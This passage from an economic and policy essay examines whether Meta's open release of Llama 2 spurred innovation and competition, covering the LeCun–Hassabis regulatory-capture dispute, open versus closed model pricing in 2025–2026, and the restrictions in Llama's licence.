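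Still, another company might not have released an equally good model on the same schedule. Habibi examined 86 models and found that developers were less likely to release a model's weights the further it was ahead of the best open alternative. A 10-point lead on MMLU was associated with a drop of 10 or 11 percentage points in the chance of release. A company with a model as good as Llama 2 would have been well ahead of Falcon and might have preferred to sell access. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of a developer's short-term costs. They conclude that developers who release weights must be looking further ahead, which not every company can afford to do.

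Llama 2 may also have helped by giving people a common starting point. Japanese developers used its design as a template, and chip companies could concentrate on making one popular family of models run well. Someone who worked out how to compress or fine-tune a Llama model could expect the method to be usable by thousands of others. If the same people had been working on five different models, they would have had to repeat more of this work.

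Some of this would have happened without Meta. The training software the Swiss team wrote for Meditron also worked with Falcon. Lambert and Brand attribute the popularity of certain model sizes, including 70 billion parameters, to the hardware people commonly have. The common starting point also had a drawback, since developers got used to building on models whose training data they could not see. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data made up 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 but only 39 per cent in 2025. Llama 2 was a prominent example of a model released without its training data, though many other developers also withheld theirs.

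### The study that Meta commissioned

Meta paid for a broader study of open-source AI by the research arm of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) reports that two-thirds of the organisations surveyed believed open-source AI was cheaper to deploy than closed models. Nearly half gave savings as a reason for choosing it, and smaller businesses were more likely to use it than large ones.

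These answers help explain why companies choose open models, but they are beliefs about cost, not measurements of it. Meta also cites an estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times more if open-source software did not exist. That estimate covers software in general, most of which has nothing to do with Llama.

The most widely quoted finding is that 89 per cent of organisations that use AI use open-source AI in some form. Meta's *New research*, a paid message on the news site Axios, instead says "some form of open source technology in their AI infrastructure". A company could fit that description by using a free programming tool such as PyTorch while paying for a closed model from OpenAI.

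The Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* makes more cautious claims than Meta's headline. It lists as a question for future research whether open-source AI directly leads to more start-ups, more patents or more efficient research. Meta had claimed something very similar in 2023, and two years later the Linux Foundation, which Meta paid to study the subject, considered the question unanswered.

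### Where Llama stands in 2026

Developers have largely switched from Llama to other models. Llama's share of new derivatives reached 44 per cent in August 2024, after the release of Llama 3.1, but Lambert and Brand found that it had fallen to 11 per cent by February 2026. By then, the share held by Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had risen to 69 per cent. Qwen also passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942 million to Llama's 476 million.

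Llama's decline looks even steeper on OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many models. Meta's models handled 37.4 per cent of open-model traffic there in January 2025 but no longer appeared in the figures a year later. Those figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, so Llama may still have had some users there. By August 2026, Meta's developer site listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 alongside its newer Muse models, but not Llama 2.

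The innovation argument was about open models in general, so this does not refute it. Developers can still download a capable model and adapt it, and they have far more to choose from than in 2023. The Swallow project based one of its recent models on OpenAI's gpt-oss, which shows how easily developers can change supplier. But much of the innovation now depends on Chinese companies, and Llama's early popularity did not give Meta a lasting standard like the one it had with PyTorch.

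Meta still publishes open weights, now under the Muse name. It first released Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, and in October 2026 it added Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judges Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, though behind the best Chinese ones, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Lambert expects many people to build on it because Western open models have tended to attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and quality. Muse Spark Open is much too large for the personal computers on which volunteers ran the first Llama, so most developers will probably have to use it through a company that can afford the hardware.

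## Did open release check the closed AI companies?

Open models have given buyers much cheaper alternatives to closed ones, and since January 2025 some have come close to the best models. But the closed companies have kept growing and still charge high prices for their strongest models. Most of the competition now comes from China, which supports Meta's argument about prices better than its argument about power.

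When Meta's speakers warned that a few companies might control AI, they mixed an economic claim with a political one. The economic claim is that free weights limit what a closed company can charge, because a customer who finds OpenAI too expensive can download a similar model and rent computers to run it. The political claim is that no small group of companies should control a technology that shapes what people know. Clegg's objection to leaving AI "in the hands of just a few large corporations", quoted by National Technology News, could express either claim.

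One claim, economic or political, could be true without the other. A company could have no power over prices because it gives its chatbot away, while its staff still decide how the chatbot answers questions about an election from hundreds of millions of people. Prices and market shares are good evidence about the economic claim but weaker evidence about the political one, which depends on who decides how a model behaves and whether people can realistically use a different one.

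### LeCun's accusation against his rivals

LeCun made the political claim most forcefully on 29 October 2023, three days before the Bletchley summit. The physicist Max Tegmark had complained on X that "snark and corporate lobbying" could not refute warnings about AI. LeCun replied that the ones lobbying were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and accused them of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to DailyAI.

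*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as industry influence over policy that produces results harmful to the public. LeCun thought frightening talk about AI would lead governments to restrict open models. He expected that a few companies from California and China would then control AI platforms and, through them, "people's entire digital diet". He worried about democracy and cultural diversity as well as competition.

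The accused companies were trying to influence the rules. Confino (2023) reported in July that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were setting up a trade organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, to help shape regulation. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, agreed with LeCun, saying that some large companies would rather not compete with open source and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction".

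Hassabis denied the charge two days after LeCun made it. He told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and was worried about three risks: immediate harms such as misinformation, misuse by people who get hold of the technology, and the difficulty of controlling much more capable systems. He wanted to discuss regulation early rather than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening" (NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*).

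Altman had told American lawmakers in May, before LeCun's posts, that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, though they would still have to "comply with things", as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI had also said, in a statement on governing superintelligence, that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. Such a rule would probably not have applied to Llama 2, which was much weaker than GPT-4.

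*Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023), a critique of what large companies mean by openness, objected that OpenAI opposed burdensome rules for its own leading model while proposing them for anything significantly stronger. The proposal would therefore spare GPT-4 and burden any model that might overtake it. But someone who sincerely believed that only much stronger models were dangerous would propose the same thing, so the threshold does not reveal OpenAI's motive.

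Geoffrey Hinton's reply was harder for LeCun and Ng to answer. Hinton wrote that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat to human existence, which did not fit the theory that big technology companies had invented that threat. LeCun said that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to protect their business, but he had not accused Hinton of lobbying. His charge is easier to defend than an accusation of lobbying, but it does not settle whether Hinton and Bengio were right about the danger.

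LeCun also made his rivals sound more united against open source than they were. Widder and colleagues report that Google told the European Union that its planned AI Act would have a "chilling effect on open collaboration". The chief executive of GitHub, which Microsoft owns, wanted the act to exempt open-source AI. Large companies, including Meta, lobbied for openness where it helped them.

LeCun's argument about the effect of regulation was stronger than his claim about his rivals' motives. A company with hundreds of lawyers can cope with a licensing system that a university laboratory could not, whatever the reasons for introducing it. In July 2026, when Hassabis, Altman and Amodei were all calling for regulation, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) raised the same worry, observing that start-ups and open-source developers would find a complex certification process much harder than OpenAI,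 Google and Anthropic would.

OpenAI answered in 2026 that the leading laboratories largely write their own rules, and that publicly accountable standards would reduce the laboratories' power. That is a fair reply, because leaving AI unregulated also leaves important decisions to a few companies. But rules could still entrench those companies if small developers of models that pose little danger had to follow them too. Governments have not regulated open models "out of existence", as LeCun feared they would, and developers have far more open models to choose from than in 2023.

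### What free weights leave concentrated

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West mainly argued that Meta could give away its weights and lose very little power, because a company needs several other things besides weights and large companies control most of them. Widder was then at Carnegie Mellon University, Whittaker at the Signal Foundation, which runs the messaging app Signal, and West at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They published a later version of their paper in *Nature* in 2024.

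The most obvious constraint is computing power. A start-up that downloads Llama 2 still has to run the model every time a customer asks a question, and for a popular product this can cost more than training did. Widder and colleagues quote one rough estimate that ChatGPT used more computing power each week than OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4. Few start-ups own enough machines, so even though the model is free, most pay large sums to rent machines from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, the companies they hoped to escape.

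Turning web pages into good training data also takes a lot of skilled work, even though anyone can download billions of them from Common Crawl, a public archive. Meta mixed seven data sets in different proportions for the first Llama. Developers pay many people, often badly, to label examples and rate answers. Someone who fine-tunes a Llama model inherits Meta's decisions about all of this and usually cannot examine them.

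Large companies also shape the tools that developers use. In 2023 three of the four lead contributors to PyTorch worked for Meta, and the fourth used to. A student who learns PyTorch and later invents a better model will probably build it in a form Meta can easily use. Zuckerberg told investors that year that PyTorch had been valuable to Meta because it was "integrated with our technology stack".

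Finally, a good product needs a way to reach customers. Google published the code of its phone system, Android, in 2007, and developers wrote a huge number of apps for it. But in 2022 the British competition authority found that Google and Apple effectively shared the market for phone systems, so Android's openness had produced very little competition there, despite producing plenty among apps.

Widder and colleagues concluded that businesses built on open models were mostly "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". Outsiders improve the model for free, the owner absorbs the improvements, and everyone gets used to the owner's way of doing things. They still accepted that openness helps people audit and adapt models, and called it necessary for a fair market but not enough to create one.

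Many supporters of openness agree with much of this. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) accepted that openness was no "magic bullet" and called for investment in public digital infrastructure. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) write that openness lets start-ups and researchers in, but giant companies can also use it to entrench themselves.

The argument works well against the idea that Llama 2 put small companies on equal terms with Meta, but less well against the economic claim. A start-up that isn't Meta's equal can still refuse OpenAI's prices if somebody offers it a good model for less.

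Free weights let many companies offer the same model. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that customers could rent the open model DeepSeek-V3 from 16 companies, which competed on price and speed. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, which Anthropic had probably set. The hosts of an open model may all rent machines from Amazon, but none can charge much for the model itself without losing customers to the others.

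Widder and colleagues also underestimated how many organizations could train a strong model. They wrote that, with few exceptions, only a handful of large technology companies could create and deploy large AI systems from start to finish. In January 2025 DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, released an open model called R1 that was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, though some analysts doubted the company's claims. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that newcomers with open models were driving rapid growth in the number of companies making and hosting models, and that the leaders changed often.

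They were right about computing power, though. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, an open model nearly as good as the best closed ones. Within days the company had to stop accepting new subscribers because it had too few machines to serve them, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) by Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy. Quarterly revenue at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in a year. Taboga concludes that open models move profits around the industry without eliminating them.

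### What one job costs

The economic claim could hardly have come true in 2023. Llama 2 was too far behind GPT-4 to replace it for customers who needed GPT-4's abilities, so at most it put pressure on weaker models such as GPT-3.5. R1 was a much better test, because it competed with one of OpenAI's best models and cost far less.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to answer 20,000 letters a month. If each letter and the relevant policy terms come to 2,000 tokens and each answer to 500, the insurer needs 40 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens a month. In January 2025 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, so the insurer would have paid $1,200 a month (40 × $15 + 10 × $60). DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, so the same work would have cost $43.90 (40 × $0.55 + 10 × $2.19).

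The table does the same sum for several models, using the prices that Taboga lists.

| Date | Model | Weights | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Open | $22.00 | $21.90 | $43.90 |
| January 2025 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Closed | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| January 2025 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | Closed | $600 | $600 | $1,200 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | Open | $56 | $44 | $100 |
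| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Closed | $80 | $60 | $140 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Open | $120 | $150 | $270 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | $400 | $500 | $900 |

An open model near the frontier is no longer necessarily cheaper than its closed competitors. R1 would have cut the insurer's bill by 96 per cent compared with o1-preview, but Kimi K3 would have cut it by only 46 per cent compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. The closed Grok 4.5 was slightly less capable but cheaper than both Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

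The saving from Kimi K3 would have been smaller still. Modern models generate reasoning text before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens on a set of tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, roughly twice the median for other models. The tests cost $2,437 to run on Kimi K3 and $3,443 on GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 29 per cent. Kimi K3 was also less than half as fast.

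It is hard to show that open models forced closed companies to lower their prices. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million output tokens. The price was $20 by 24 September, when *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) recorded OpenAI's prices. The timing fits pressure from the open model Kimi K3, which cost $15. But OpenAI also had cheaper closed rivals, including Grok 4.5 at $6, and may have found ways to run its model more efficiently. It was still charging $180 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so any pressure to cut prices did not extend to its most expensive products.

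Nagle and Yue think cheap open models probably restrain the prices of closed ones, but they did not measure this directly. They found that prices within each family of models barely moved between May and September 2025. Companies seem to compete more by releasing a better or cheaper new model than by discounting an old one.

### How far open models have caught up, and how much people use them

Open models now match new closed models sooner than they used to. Nagle and Yue measured the delay on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The best open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed one in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index when it appeared in July 2026, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook all three.

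The gap between open and closed models now depends heavily on the task. On one set of computer security problems, *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found that open models matched the strongest closed ones if they had enough steps to finish. One of them, GLM-5.3-flash, cost less than a tenth as much. Each model attempted only 50 tasks, once each, so small differences in scores mean little.

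People were slow to take advantage of this. Nagle and Yue studied traffic on the OpenRouter service between May and September 2025 and found that closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens and brought in 96 per cent of the revenue, although open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens and closed ones $1.86. In one September week, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million there, while DeepSeek's, the most successful open models, earned $76,000.

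Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's tokens handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI then fell from 62 per cent in a week of January 2026 to 23 per cent in a week of July. The four companies' own traffic almost tripled over that period, but total traffic grew nearly eightfold.

The four companies' share of revenue was almost certainly higher than 23 per cent. If average 2025 prices still applied and all the other models were open, the four would have earned about 70 per cent. This is a rough illustration, since prices had changed and some of the other models were closed.

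OpenRouter is also an unusual market. It handled less than 1 per cent of spending on access to language models in 2025, and its customers chose it because it makes switching easy. Its figures leave out companies that run open models on their own machines, large firms that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and chatbot subscriptions. The July figures are good evidence that developers will switch when it is easy, but weak evidence of what most people use.

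### Why buyers keep paying for closed models

Some buyers pay more for a closed model because it is better at something important. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. The closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.5 per cent higher than the open GLM-5.1 and cost 5.5 times as much ($20.68 against $3.73 for the whole test). A hospital might reasonably consider the extra $17 a small price for better advice, though even the better model scored only 0.372 out of 1.

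Taboga emphasises that most customers buy a service, of which the weights are only one part. An insurer also needs software that connects the model to its records, machines that stay available, and a supplier it can hold responsible if customers' details leak. None of these comes with the downloaded weights, and the insurer may have spent months building its systems around one company's model. Hosting companies can meet some of these needs. Frank Nagle, who studied OpenRouter with Daniel Yue, compares them to Red Hat, which sells support for the free operating system Linux (MIT Sloan).

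Price also seems to matter less than expected. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10 per cent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. The study compared different models, so this does not show what would happen if one company cut its prices. But it fits the study's finding that customers used closed models for valuable work and open ones for large amounts of lower-value work.

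Nagle and Yue suspect that many buyers are overpaying. In the summer of 2025, the open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming and cost less than a tenth as much, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching in all such cases would have saved buyers about $25 billion in 2025. Their calculation treats a model as better if it scores higher on a test and costs less, which leaves out reliability, support and the cost of switching. They acknowledge this, and the true saving is probably much smaller. Nagle works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source.

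They estimate that open models actually saved their users between $350 million and $1.2 billion that year, compared with the cheapest closed models that were at least as good. Those savings were only 1 to 3.5 per cent of total spending. On this evidence, open models had checked closed companies' prices only modestly by 2025.

Larger savings can overcome buyers' reluctance. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Customers who stay may also benefit, because they can mention the possibility of leaving when they negotiate. List prices would not show any discounts they get this way.

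### Most of the competition now comes from China

In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open. Another American company, Reflection, announced its first open-weight model, Beam, but had not yet published the weights. Lambert writes that without these two models, Chinese companies would have had more than 20 open models better than the best Western one. He thinks the two models roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models. Until then, the best American open models had been largely irrelevant to customers who needed top performance.

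China's lead is good evidence for the economic claim. If free weights restrain prices, it matters little to a buyer whether the weights come from Meta or Moonshot. China's lead also means competition no longer depends on Meta's generosity, a dependence that worried supporters such as Amjad Masad in 2023.

Some of the competition from open models affects other open-model companies instead of closed ones. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, shares in two Chinese rivals, Zhipu AI (Z.AI) and MiniMax, fell by 35 and 17 per cent within two days. Contracts that track the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5 and 2 per cent. Taboga warns against reading too much into these figures, because a war and a wider fall in chip stocks also affected markets that week. The figures still fit his view that companies with loyal customers and their own products are less threatened by a free model.

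Chinese developers may also rely on the companies they compete with. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such material for Kimi K3. If copying explains much of the Chinese companies' progress, closed developers could slow them by hiding more of their models' work. Taboga doubts that copying answers is enough, because a model that has only imitated another does not learn to recover from its own mistakes during long tasks.

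The change is more awkward for the political claim. LeCun had told the Senate that American openness would keep the leading models aligned with American values. He also listed Chinese companies among those he feared would control people's information. A school in Kenya can now choose among models from California, Hangzhou and Beijing, run one on its own computers and retrain it, which is much more freedom than renting GPT-4 allowed in 2023. But a company still decided what the model originally learned. Researchers have documented censorship in Chinese AI services, and running a model locally keeps the school's data private but doesn't undo the model's training.

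By 2026 Altman was making a version of LeCun's argument. He warned about control of AI by a few powerful players and argued for open models, according to TechRadar, while OpenAI kept its best ones closed. Amodei has moved the other way. In July he called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help China build open models, though he did not support banning such models (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)).

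Those controls would matter because the supply of strong open models still depends on a few companies. By mid-October, Moonshot and Z.AI had released no major successors to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which dated from July and August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released stronger closed models in the meantime. People can keep using the weights they already have, but as those models age, they do less to hold down the price of new ones.

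## Did Meta's licence and commercial interests undercut its case?

Meta let most people use Llama 2 largely as they liked, but it required the largest companies to ask for permission and barred everyone from using the model to improve competing ones. These terms weakened Meta's arguments about scrutiny and innovation a little, and its argument about control more. Meta also had business reasons for openness, which Zuckerberg explained to investors. Those reasons suggest that Meta would stay open only while openness suited it, though they do not make his arguments wrong.

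### What users had to accept

The terms of Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* are generous to an ordinary user. Anyone who accepts them may use, copy, alter and pass on the model worldwide for free, and owns their changes. Users who pass it on must include the agreement and a copyright notice. The model comes with no warranty, and if users break the terms, Meta can end their licence and they must delete the model. The insurer that wanted help with its customers' letters could have accepted these terms without much worry.

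A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the month before the release, needed separate permission from Meta, which could refuse for any reason. Until Meta agreed, the company could not use Llama 2 at all, even for research. The count included every product offered by the company and its affiliates, whether or not it contained AI. A games company with 800 million monthly players, for example, would have needed permission to try Llama 2 in its payroll department.

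This clause counts a company's users only once, for June 2023, as Fortune reported at the time. OpenUK read it as a limit that a successful company might one day reach, but a start-up that reached 700 million users in 2025 could go on using Llama 2 for free. It could not rely on getting the next model, though, because Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* contain the same clause with new dates.

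The licence barred users of every size from using Llama 2, or "any output or results" from it, to improve any other large language model. Suppose a university wanted to train its own small model to answer schoolchildren's science questions. It could ask Llama 2 to write 50,000 sample answers, which is much cheaper than paying people to write them. Under the licence, it could use those answers to fine-tune another copy of Llama 2, but not to train its own model.

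Users also had to follow the Acceptable Use Policy, which bans crime, deception and work on weapons. Some of the bans are broad enough to cover legitimate work. For example, the ban on dangerous activities related to "regulated/controlled substances" could apply to a hospital's research on morphine.

Under another term, a user who sues anyone, alleging that Llama 2 or its output infringes the user's own rights, loses the licence on the day the case begins. A novelist who relied on Llama 2 and then discovered that Meta had trained it on her books would have to choose between suing and keeping the model.

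### Was it open source?

In July 2023, the Open Source Initiative objected to Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it said it was pleased that Meta was lowering the barriers to powerful AI. But it accused the company of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions", and asked for a correction.

The objection rests on point 5 of the Initiative's definition, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and point 6, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, meaning the purposes for which people use the work. Meta's clause on very large companies discriminates against some users, and its Acceptable Use Policy excludes some purposes. The Initiative did not discuss the ban on improving other models, but building language models is a field of endeavour, so that clause also appears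 to fail point 6.

The Open Source Initiative accepted that Meta might want to limit competitors' use of Llama. It objected only to Meta calling a licence with such limits open source.

The Initiative says a developer cannot forbid even harmful uses, because nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. Developers could put Linux, a free operating system, into medical devices, aircraft and rockets because its licence did not limit them to particular uses. Meta's policy excludes critical infrastructure and controlled substances, where a language model might do a lot of good. The Initiative also argued that even a duty to obey the law causes trouble when laws conflict or are unjust.

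People who thought Llama 2 was dangerous are unlikely to have preferred a licence that allowed every use. But the bans in Meta's policy probably restricted honest users more than dishonest ones, because a water company's lawyers will obey the policy and a fraudster will ignore it.

Other supporters of openness also rejected Meta's label. EleutherAI praised the licence as Meta's most permissive yet but said the company was spreading "misinformation" by calling the model open source, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*.

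The "open source" label is useful because programmers who see it know they can use the package for any purpose without asking permission. With Llama 2, they had to read Meta's terms first, and perhaps ask a lawyer whether their project counted as critical infrastructure. The Open Source Initiative's director, Stefano Maffulli, later told the Financial Times that Meta was confusing users and "polluting" the term, according to It's FOSS's *OSI Calls Out Meta for its Misleading 'Open Source' AI Models*.

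Meta kept calling its Llama models open source. The Open Source Initiative complained in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the Llama 3 licences failed on the same two points as Llama 2's, and that Meta had also begun to exclude people in the European Union. A reply on the initiative's forum quotes a similar exclusion in the Llama 4 licence that applies to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

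The Initiative exaggerated when it wrote that all the earlier restrictions remained. By Llama 3.2, Meta had dropped the ban on using its models to improve other models. In 2026 it released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called that licence a step up from the "janky" Llama ones.

### The missing training data

Meta's licence for Llama 2 covers the weights and the code for training, fine-tuning and running the model, but not the text used to train it. The Open Source Initiative wrote its original definition of open source for software, which a programmer can rebuild from the source code alone, but rebuilding a language model also requires knowing what went into its training.

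In October 2024 the Initiative therefore published a separate Open Source AI Definition. A developer can meet it without publishing the training data, but must describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta disagreed with the new definition, saying that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that earlier ones did not fit the complexity of modern models.

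Meta's concern about data was reasonable, since some of it may be private or belong to other people, and some supporters of open source also criticised the new definition. But the complexity of AI does not explain the clause about companies with 700 million users, and the Initiative pointed out that Llama's licences already failed the old definition.

The public learned more about Llama 2's data from a lawsuit than from the release. Thirteen authors sued Meta for copyright infringement. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that about two-thirds of the training data for the first two Llamas came from the web archive Common Crawl. The rest came from sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and Books3, a database containing books by the plaintiffs.

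Meta's later disclosures are still general. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists the kinds of sources Meta used for Llama 4. They include public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta's chatbot, although Meta had kept data from its own products out of Llama 2. The list helps people worried about privacy, but it doesn't help researchers trace a particular mistake to the documents that caused it.

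### Which arguments the restrictions weaken

Meta's argument about scrutiny mostly holds despite the licence. A university could download Llama 2, examine its internals and publish any fault it found without asking Meta. The clause on very large companies excluded few testers, but some of the excluded companies were among the best equipped. Google's researchers, for example, needed Meta's permission even to study the model.

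Llama 2's Acceptable Use Policy bans generating malicious code and makes no exception for security research. A tester who asks the model for a computer virus, to see whether it refuses, therefore breaks the terms if it writes one. Meta plainly did not mean to stop such tests, because the same policy gives an address for reporting risky output, but testers had to rely on Meta's goodwill.

The ban on improving other models conflicts more seriously with Meta's promises about safety. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would help to spread outsiders' improvements and "make the AI that everyone uses safer", according to MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. Suppose a researcher used Llama 2 to find a trick that also got past another open model's safeguards. Read literally, the licence forbade her to train the other model to resist the trick, because she would be using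 Llama 2's results to improve it. Meta would probably never have enforced the clause here, but the licence contained no exception for such work.

The missing training data limits scrutiny the most. If Llama 2 does well on a medical exam, for example, outsiders cannot check whether the questions were in that data.

For the argument about innovation, the ban on using Llama 2 to improve other models matters more than the missing training data, since few people could afford to repeat the training anyway. The ban did not affect the Swiss doctors' model or the Japanese one, because both teams altered Llama 2 itself, which the licence allowed. But it barred people from using Llama 2 to build a model that might replace it.

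The restrictions most weaken Meta's argument about control. Meta objected to a few companies controlling AI, yet it kept the right to decide whether its largest competitors could use Llama 2 and whether anyone could use it to train a rival model. A start-up could switch from OpenAI's models to Llama 2, but it would need Meta's permission to use Llama 2 to train a replacement.

A defender of Meta could reply that the user limit restricts companies that already have too much power. If Google could resell Llama 2 without paying Meta, it might use Meta's work to strengthen its position in cloud computing, which is a reasonable argument for making Google pay. But Meta itself had 3.8 billion monthly users, and the clause left the decision to Meta alone. This gave one giant company some power over the others rather than spreading power more widely.

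### What Zuckerberg told investors

Meta told investors that it expected to gain from openness. On a call in April 2023, transcribed in Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), Zuckerberg said that most companies training language models kept them closed because of their business models. Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sell cloud computing, so it had less reason to keep its software closed.

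Mark Zuckerberg said it was "way better" for Meta if the whole industry standardised on the tools Meta used. Other companies would then improve those tools, and wider use could lower costs, as it had with Meta's server designs. Other companies would also find it easier to connect their products to Meta's.

Meta had never published the code for its core products, and Zuckerberg said that some of its AI work would have to stay private to create "unique value" for those products. He expected Meta to be more open with the basic models.

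In July 2023, eight days after releasing Llama 2, Mark Zuckerberg gave investors more reasons for making it openly available. He said it helped with recruiting, because many of the best engineers want to work at the company that builds what everyone else uses, and they arrive already knowing its tools. He also hoped that outsiders would make Llama cheaper to run, as volunteers had done by compressing the first version. Meta expected to spend between $27 billion and $30 billion that year on data centres, servers and other capital projects. Cutting that by 1 per cent would save at least $270 million, although only part of the money was for AI.

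Zuckerberg explained the clause on very large companies as a way to get paid. He said that if Microsoft, Amazon or Google was going to resell Llama 2, Meta should get "some portion of the revenue", and that it had already started to make such deals. He did not expect the deals to bring in much money in the near term. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, added that Llama would not produce a separate line of revenue from business customers.

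His explanation does not quite match the clause. A cloud company with fewer than 700 million users could resell Llama 2 without paying Meta. A social network with more than 700 million would need permission even if it had no cloud business. The clause therefore gave Facebook and Instagram some protection from their largest rivals, whether or not Meta wrote it for that purpose. MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 2Q'23 Earnings Update*, a newsletter whose author owned Meta shares, pointed out to investors that if Llama became the industry standard, Meta's main competitors would not get it for free.

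### Why Meta might want language models to be cheap

Zuckerberg's reasons fit a strategy known as commoditising a complement. Two products are complements if people use them together, so when the price of one falls, demand for the other rises. Commoditising a product means making it so common and easy to replace that nobody can charge much for it.

If guests will spend $200 in total on a night at an island hotel, and the only ferry charges $80, the hotel can charge at most $120. If several ferries compete and the fare drops to $20, the hotel can charge up to $180. The hotel might therefore pay an engineer to design a good ferry and give the plans to anyone willing to run one. Islanders who never stay at the hotel would benefit, but the hotel would also make money.

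Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, which brought in $31.5 billion of its $32 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2023. On the July earnings call, Zuckerberg described how AI could help Meta sell more of it. Businesses buy ads that invite people to start a chat on WhatsApp or Messenger, but then they need staff to reply. Zuckerberg said this was one reason business messaging had taken off in countries with cheap labour, such as Thailand and Vietnam. If every business had an AI agent to answer its messages, business messaging could take off everywhere.

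Meta was already earning $10 billion a year from ads that open a chat. The less it costs to run an AI agent, the more businesses can afford one. A company whose main business is selling access to a language model has the opposite interest, because cheap models reduce what it can charge.

Depending on other companies' technology had also caused Meta problems. Zuckerberg complained on the July call that Apple and others would not let Meta build features it wanted, and that Apple's limits on tracking had hurt small businesses. He was defending Meta's spending on headsets, not the release of Llama 2, but Meta would have run the same risk if it had come to rely on OpenAI's or Google's models. A widely used open model made such reliance less likely.

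This strategy explains why Meta wanted cheap models better than it explains why Meta had to supply them. Meta would get some benefits only from releasing its own model, such as easier recruiting and outside improvements it could use directly. But it could get cheap AI from anyone who released a good enough model.

### The payments from hosting companies

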